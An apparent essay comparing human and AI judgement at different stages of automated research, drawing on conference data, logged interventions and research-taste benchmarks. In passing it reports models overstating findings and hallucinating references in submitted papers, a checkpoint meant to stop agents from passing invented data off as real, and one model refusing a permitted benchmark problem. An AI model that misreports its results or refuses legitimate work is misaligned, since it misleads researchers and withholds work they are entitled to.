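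The conference's public data could support a better comparison. According to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025), the data include each paper's category at each stage, its review scores, an AI audit of its code and an overall autonomy score out of 12. The overall score can't show when humans were involved, because a paper with human work at the first two stages and AI work at the last two would get the same score as one with the opposite pattern. The separate categories would let someone compare these two groups while holding the total amount of human work equal. The code audits would also be a more relevant outcome than acceptance for judging claim faithfulness. Careful teams might still prefer one pattern, so settling the question would require random assignment.

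Many of the problems that authors reported arose in the work they had mostly left to AI. They complained that the models overstated weak findings and that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated". An automatic check found at least one suspicious reference in 142 of the 253 submissions. Some of these references may be real, because the check flagged any that a web search couldn't match.

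A good hypothesis doesn't prevent these errors in what papers claim. The errors support the case for late review, but Bianchi and colleagues don't say whether papers with more human writing had fewer false references. Authors also complained about faulty code and unoriginal experimental ideas, so the earlier stages had problems too.

### Nine interventions in ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention in their ten-week image-recognition project, which shows what the researchers did in a way that a disclosed percentage can't. The agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the result. The researchers intervened nine times, counting the initial instructions.

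| Timing | What the researchers did | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Set the question, the limits and the workflow | None yet |
| Mid-run | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | It kept checking the job queue |
| Mid-run | Gave it access to the literature, required it to ground its ideas in that literature and allowed changes to the code | Only 6 of the last 29 ideas had helped |
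| Mid-run | Moved to a larger model and harder images, and told it to tune the training again | Old settings might not suit the new task |
| Mid-run | Asked for new structures instead of more tuning | Progress had stalled |
| Mid-run | Made it read its full log and keep a summary | The log had grown too long for it to use well |
| Mid-run | Required bold ideas and a check of their novelty, with five examples | It kept making small changes to its best design |
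| Mid-run | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection | None, since this was a planned increase in difficulty |
| After | Ended the project | Only 2 of the last 18 ideas had helped |

The third intervention had the clearest effect on the agent's behaviour. Before it, 5% of the agent's ideas changed the code and the rest changed only settings, but afterwards 76% changed the code. The share of ideas that improved the model stayed about the same, at 36% before and 38% after, although improvements usually get harder to find as a model gets better. Accuracy on the first image collection, CIFAR-10, rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

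Safdar and Saadeldin point out that they changed several things at once, so they can't attribute the improvement to literature access alone. They also had no second run without the intervention. Before anyone redirected the agent, its first idea, adding a standard component that the starting design lacked, had already produced about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10.

The move to harder images shows why advice that was right early in a run can become wrong later. Regularization makes training harder so that a model doesn't memorise its examples. Removing one form of it had raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the small task, but lowered it by 0.60 points on the larger one. The agent didn't recheck such settings until the researchers told it to. A reviewer who approved the original plan could have prevented this only by anticipating the change of task.

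### MatHarness and the confounded claim

*MatHarness* logs 16 human interventions in one study of copper–zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol. The agents investigated whether molecules on the catalyst's surface draw zinc atoms to the surface or drive them into the metal. They screened 171 arrangements of atoms with a fast approximate model and then ran 50 slower, more accurate calculations.

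Nine of the 16 interventions were approvals at forks, where the study could go in more than one direction.

| Timing | What the person approved | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | One of the proposed studies and its plan | Several competing ideas |
| Mid-run | The same numerical precision for every surface | Surfaces with different settings weren't comparable |
| Mid-run | Computing time for the cases the fast model ranked highest | Too many cases to calculate accurately |
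| Mid-run | A test of the fast model against accurate calculations | Nobody knew how reliable it was |
| Mid-run | Using the fast model only to order the queue | Its predictions had proved wrong |
| Mid-run | Keeping calculations that had levelled off | 29 of the 50 missed the strict standard |
| Mid-run | Extending the study to zinc-rich alloys | The results covered only copper-rich ones |
| Mid-run | A new comparison with equal amounts of formate | The draft's main claim was confounded |
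| After | The revised claims | The draft had claimed too much |

The second approval is a borderline case because it came after test calculations but before the main ones. The other seven interventions were the original question, three technical fixes, a rule for excluding distorted structures and two changes of goal.

The last two approvals in the table belong to the same episode. The draft claimed that formate, one of the molecules involved in making methanol, draws zinc to the surface on one face of the copper crystal and drives it away on another. An AI auditor noticed that the first face had more than twice as much formate on it, so the amount could explain the difference. The person approved new calculations at matched amounts. A little formate drew zinc to the surface on both faces, and formate drove zinc away on the second face only when there was more of it. The agents withdrew the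 original claim, and the person signed off on the corrected version.

Nobody caught this design flaw until it appeared as a claim in the draft, and the late review could repair it because the pipeline could still run new calculations. However, the AI auditor found the flaw. The person only redirected computing time from a less important calculation, and the study doesn't show whether the agents would have chosen differently on their own.

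The decision to keep the 29 calculations is more questionable, because relaxing a standard after calculations have started risks bias that a rule in the original plan would have avoided. There may be good physical reasons to accept a calculation that has stopped changing, and *MatHarness* labels these as best-effort results. The log at least makes the decision visible, because people can't edit the files directly or give the agents instructions off the record.

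Both lists of nine happen to have one intervention before the experiments, seven in the middle and one at the end. The engineers' two interventions in *MLE Agents* were also mid-run. These counts don't measure how valuable guidance is at each stage, because long studies offer many chances to step in between the first experiment and the last. The initial instructions affect every later experiment, while some of the mid-run interventions only fixed minor technical problems.

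### What NORA asks people to approve

*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-stage pipeline for research with geographic data, with checkpoints that its designers chose in advance. People supply the topic and make decisions at six other points.

Three of these decisions come before the experiments. The person chooses a research idea, authorises access to sensitive or very large datasets, and approves any synthetic data before the agents use it. Approving synthetic data directly guards against agents passing off invented data as real.

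The other three come afterwards. If the automated review of the results gets stuck, a person resolves the problem. She must then approve a summary of the findings before the agents start writing the paper, and the finished paper before submission. Approving the summary first is a sensible way to catch an exaggerated claim before the agents repeat it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion.

These checkpoints show which failures Zhou and colleagues expected, but not how often people caught them. NORA's description also doesn't include a separate step where a person approves the experimental design after the data is chosen and before the first results. Its agents are given written guidance on choosing spatial methods, and other agents criticise the work for up to four rounds after there are results. But if the guidance doesn't prevent a confounded comparison, the experiment can run before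 a person reviews its design.

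## Choosing experiments: human experts compared with models

NORA has no step in which a person approves the design. Such a step helps only if her judgement adds something to the agents' own. Suppose the agents catch 70% of serious design flaws and she catches 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 15% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.5) get past both, compared with 30% for the agents alone. If she notices only flaws that the agents also notice, she catches no additional flaws. She may also reject a sound design.

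A human reviewer can therefore be useful without being better than the model, as long as she notices things the model misses. Whether she does depends on what she is deciding. An early reviewer of the spam study might have to judge whether duplicate emails are a promising subject, which experiment she would learn most from at this point, or whether the plan fits the time limit and uses a suitable test. Studies of "research taste" don't always separate these decisions, but people and models compare quite differently on each.

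### Which experiment to run next

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts and 20 language models work on the same eight open-ended machine-learning problems. They keep the problems secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. The task is to select the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

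The expert or model described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature first, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

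Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by comparing how much computing two attempts needed to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score where the expert finished after 40, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a lower score after 40 hours, and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A model gets no credit for exceeding the expert's final score, so for the newest models Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency relative to Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units.

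Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for the experts. The comparison was demanding because it set the average of a model's attempts against the best human attempt. But multipliers for individual problems often differed by orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor predictor of who would do better on a particular study. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight problems, leaving seven.

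Models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares models' choices with researchers' choices in real work. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed several models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model, Mythos Preview, above the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

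This doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the person, because Anthropic selected moments when the person had gone wrong. If people and models each chose well 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would choose well at 70% of the moments when the person didn't. The result suggests that their mistakes only partly overlap, which is when a second opinion is useful.

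### When the best experiment is only lucky

To measure how informative an experiment e would be, Guo (2026), in *ProbeAudit*, calculates how widely the predictions of rival explanations spread:

V(e) = Σ p_h (m_h − m̄)².

Here p_h is the probability of explanation h, m_h is the average result expected under it, and m̄ is the average of m_h over all explanations, weighted by probability. Suppose a spam filter has become less accurate, and the cause is equally likely to be wrong labels or too little training data. If retraining the filter should give 90% accuracy under one explanation and 80% under the other, m̄ is 85% and the score is 0.5 × 5² + 0.5 × 5² = 25. If the expected accuracy is 85% under both, the score is zero and the experiment is useless for telling them apart.

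The agent has to estimate these predictions from a few pilot runs, and chance can make a useless experiment look informative. Because the score squares the differences, noise in either direction raises the estimated score of an experiment whose true score is zero. Suppose pilot results vary with a standard deviation of two points, and the agent considers ten useless experiments with one pilot run per explanation. There is an even chance that at least one will show a difference of 5.2 points or more. With eight runs per explanation, there is an even chance that at least one will show a difference of only 1.8 points or more.

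Guo used 167,328 stored training runs of small models to check how many runs a reliable choice takes. Most tests had six possible faults and eight possible experiments, so repeating each combination 32 times took 1,536 runs per decision. With that many runs, Guo could certify in 38.1% of cases that the chosen experiment scored within 10% of the best one. Concentrating the same number of runs on the leading experiment and its closest rival raised this to 48.1%. The best experiment differed between two separate sets of reference runs in 8.3% of cases, and in 56.7% on one noisy dataset.

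An uncertified choice isn't necessarily bad. The selected experiment scored only 0.91% below the best on average, because chance often determines the choice between nearly equal experiments. Guo tested simple scripted rules, not people or language models, so the results show how hard the problem is but not whether people or models handle it better.

In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read for *TasteVal*, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Before the run starts, a person could advise the model to measure this variation and ignore smaller improvements, without knowing which experiment will work.

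### Which direction to pursue

Experts are much less reliable when they choose between whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

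The two pairs assigned to each question didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare their preferences independently. The table shows how often the pairs agreed on the better of two proposals for the same question, grouped by the first researcher's confidence. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
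| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise also depends on keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, which leaves 65 comparisons.

An agreement rate of 53% is bad news for a pipeline in which one person approves the plan. Suppose one proposal really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability a. Two reviewers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and 53% agreement implies that a is about 62%. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right about 68% of the time, and a vote of five about 72%. The confident judgements after discussion do better, since 68% agreement implies that a is 80%. (If reviewers share the same misconceptions, these figures are too high.)

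A reviewer should probably say how sure she is, and leave the agents' choice of experiment alone when she is unsure. *SciPredict* (2026) supports this. It tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, and experts were right only about 20% of the time, compared with 14% to 26% for models. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models' confidence did not show which of their predictions were reliable.

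In the recorded discussions for *TASTE*, 17% of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier work, both of which would be easy to prevent. Disagreements due to different expectations about what would work (23%) or different views of what matters (21%) were harder to settle.

### How models scored on TASTE

The benchmark itself contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. That is much better than 53%, but the pairs were chosen because the answer seemed clear, and about 40% of the labels come from a single researcher.

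The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 5, and on four of their problems it was about as efficient as the expert baseline, with a multiplier of 1.12. A model can evidently be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at predicting which project experts will prefer.

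The scoring rules may explain part of the models' low score. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about four matches on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Researchers had to ignore this under the scoring rules, but it matters in a real pipeline, where a plan should answer the question.

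The labels also record only the researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the 135 projects. A model that disagreed with the researchers may therefore sometimes have been right.

### Ratings before and after the work

One earlier study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), did carry out the projects. It had 43 researchers each execute a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the detailed figures for 24 model-written ideas and 19 human ones. Scores run from 1 to 10.

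| Expected or actual effectiveness | Idea only | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers who saw only the ideas expected the model-written ones to work better. After roughly 100 hours of work on each project, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Scores for the model-written ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and this result is statistically significant. The people who carried out the projects changed only experimental details, about three per project, so changes to the ideas probably didn't cause the fall.

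This is a reason for caution about early human review as well as about models, because a reviewer who picks the most promising proposal from a list may be picking the one that merely reads best. But the model that wrote these ideas is now old, and newer ones may write proposals that hold up better.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. The study gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched those papers only about 18% as well as the papers matched each other. Agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

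An unusual idea may be a good one that people overlooked, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to compare proposals and papers blind. The proposals scored furthest below the papers on expected success, and those unlike any human paper did worst. But several of the six models were small or old, and the human authors could react to developments in 2026 that the agents couldn't see. And ratings like "expected success" proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues.

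### Whether the design can work

Models seem to be better at designing a study than at choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* by asking 19 models for proposals to study cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which.

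GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but graders preferred the designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to Snyder's. Snyder's questions still mostly won on importance, although the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. The comparison of designs may favor the models because some of the papers are decades old. Snyder's designs also had to work with real data, while the graders judged the models' designs on paper.

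Writing a good experimental design is different from recognising a bad one. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each planned experiment could test its hypothesis. They labelled the proposals using the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

| Instructions to the model | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
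|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

About 42% of the proposals were unsound. With the standard instructions, 37% of the proposals the models approved were unsound, so their approval was weak evidence that a proposal was sound. The strict instructions reduced this to 28%, but the models then rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

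The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect flaws that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the low agreement in *TASTE* is a reason to be cautious about such labels. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also several generations old.

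These results would support early human review if people did better, but Ho and colleagues didn't measure how accurately people spot the same flaws. Their task also doesn't cover feasibility. *TASTE* deliberately excludes it. Its instructions to researchers were not to penalise a poor choice of dataset and to accept projects slightly too large for the time available. In *TasteVal*, an oversized experiment wastes computing time and can lower the score, but the score also reflects every other decision.

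None of these studies compares how well people and models judge whether a design is feasible and its statistical test suitable. The case for early review is supposed to be strongest for this check. Researchers could make the comparison by planting known faults, such as an unavailable dataset or a Wilcoxon test with only five repetitions, in otherwise good plans and having people and models look for them separately and together.

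### What only the person knows

Some early guidance depends on what a person knows rather than on better judgement. A person may know that a dataset's licence forbids the planned use, that the laboratory needs the processors on Friday, or that the reported improvement is too small to matter. Even a stronger model can't work these things out if nobody has written them down. HLER's study of Chinese health insurance needed similar knowledge about when counties joined the scheme, although a model could have found that in the literature.

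The goal is the most important thing people supply. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a measure of success and a way to check it, but they also made "messy" versions of four problems that withheld the measure. On these versions, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried the messy versions. Still, the results suggest that a model that needs little help choosing experiments may benefit a lot from a clear statement of what the experiments are for.

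Anthropic describes a project with the same division of labour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and AI agents designed every experiment. The agents looked for ways to have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined working time, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

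People may also notice when an agent is stuck, as with the agent that kept its strategy until someone told it to switch. Better models may need this help less. On *TasteVal*, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

*TasteVal* barred the experts from using AI in their decisions and gave the models no expert advice, so its results show only which does better alone. Adding a third group, in which an expert comments on the model's plan before the first experiment, would measure the effect of early guidance.

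On problems this small, the expert's advice might cost more than it saves. Jaffe and Sherburn used rates of $119 an hour for an expert and $2.50 an hour for a processor. At those rates, half an hour of advice costs about as much as 24 of the 40 hours of computing.
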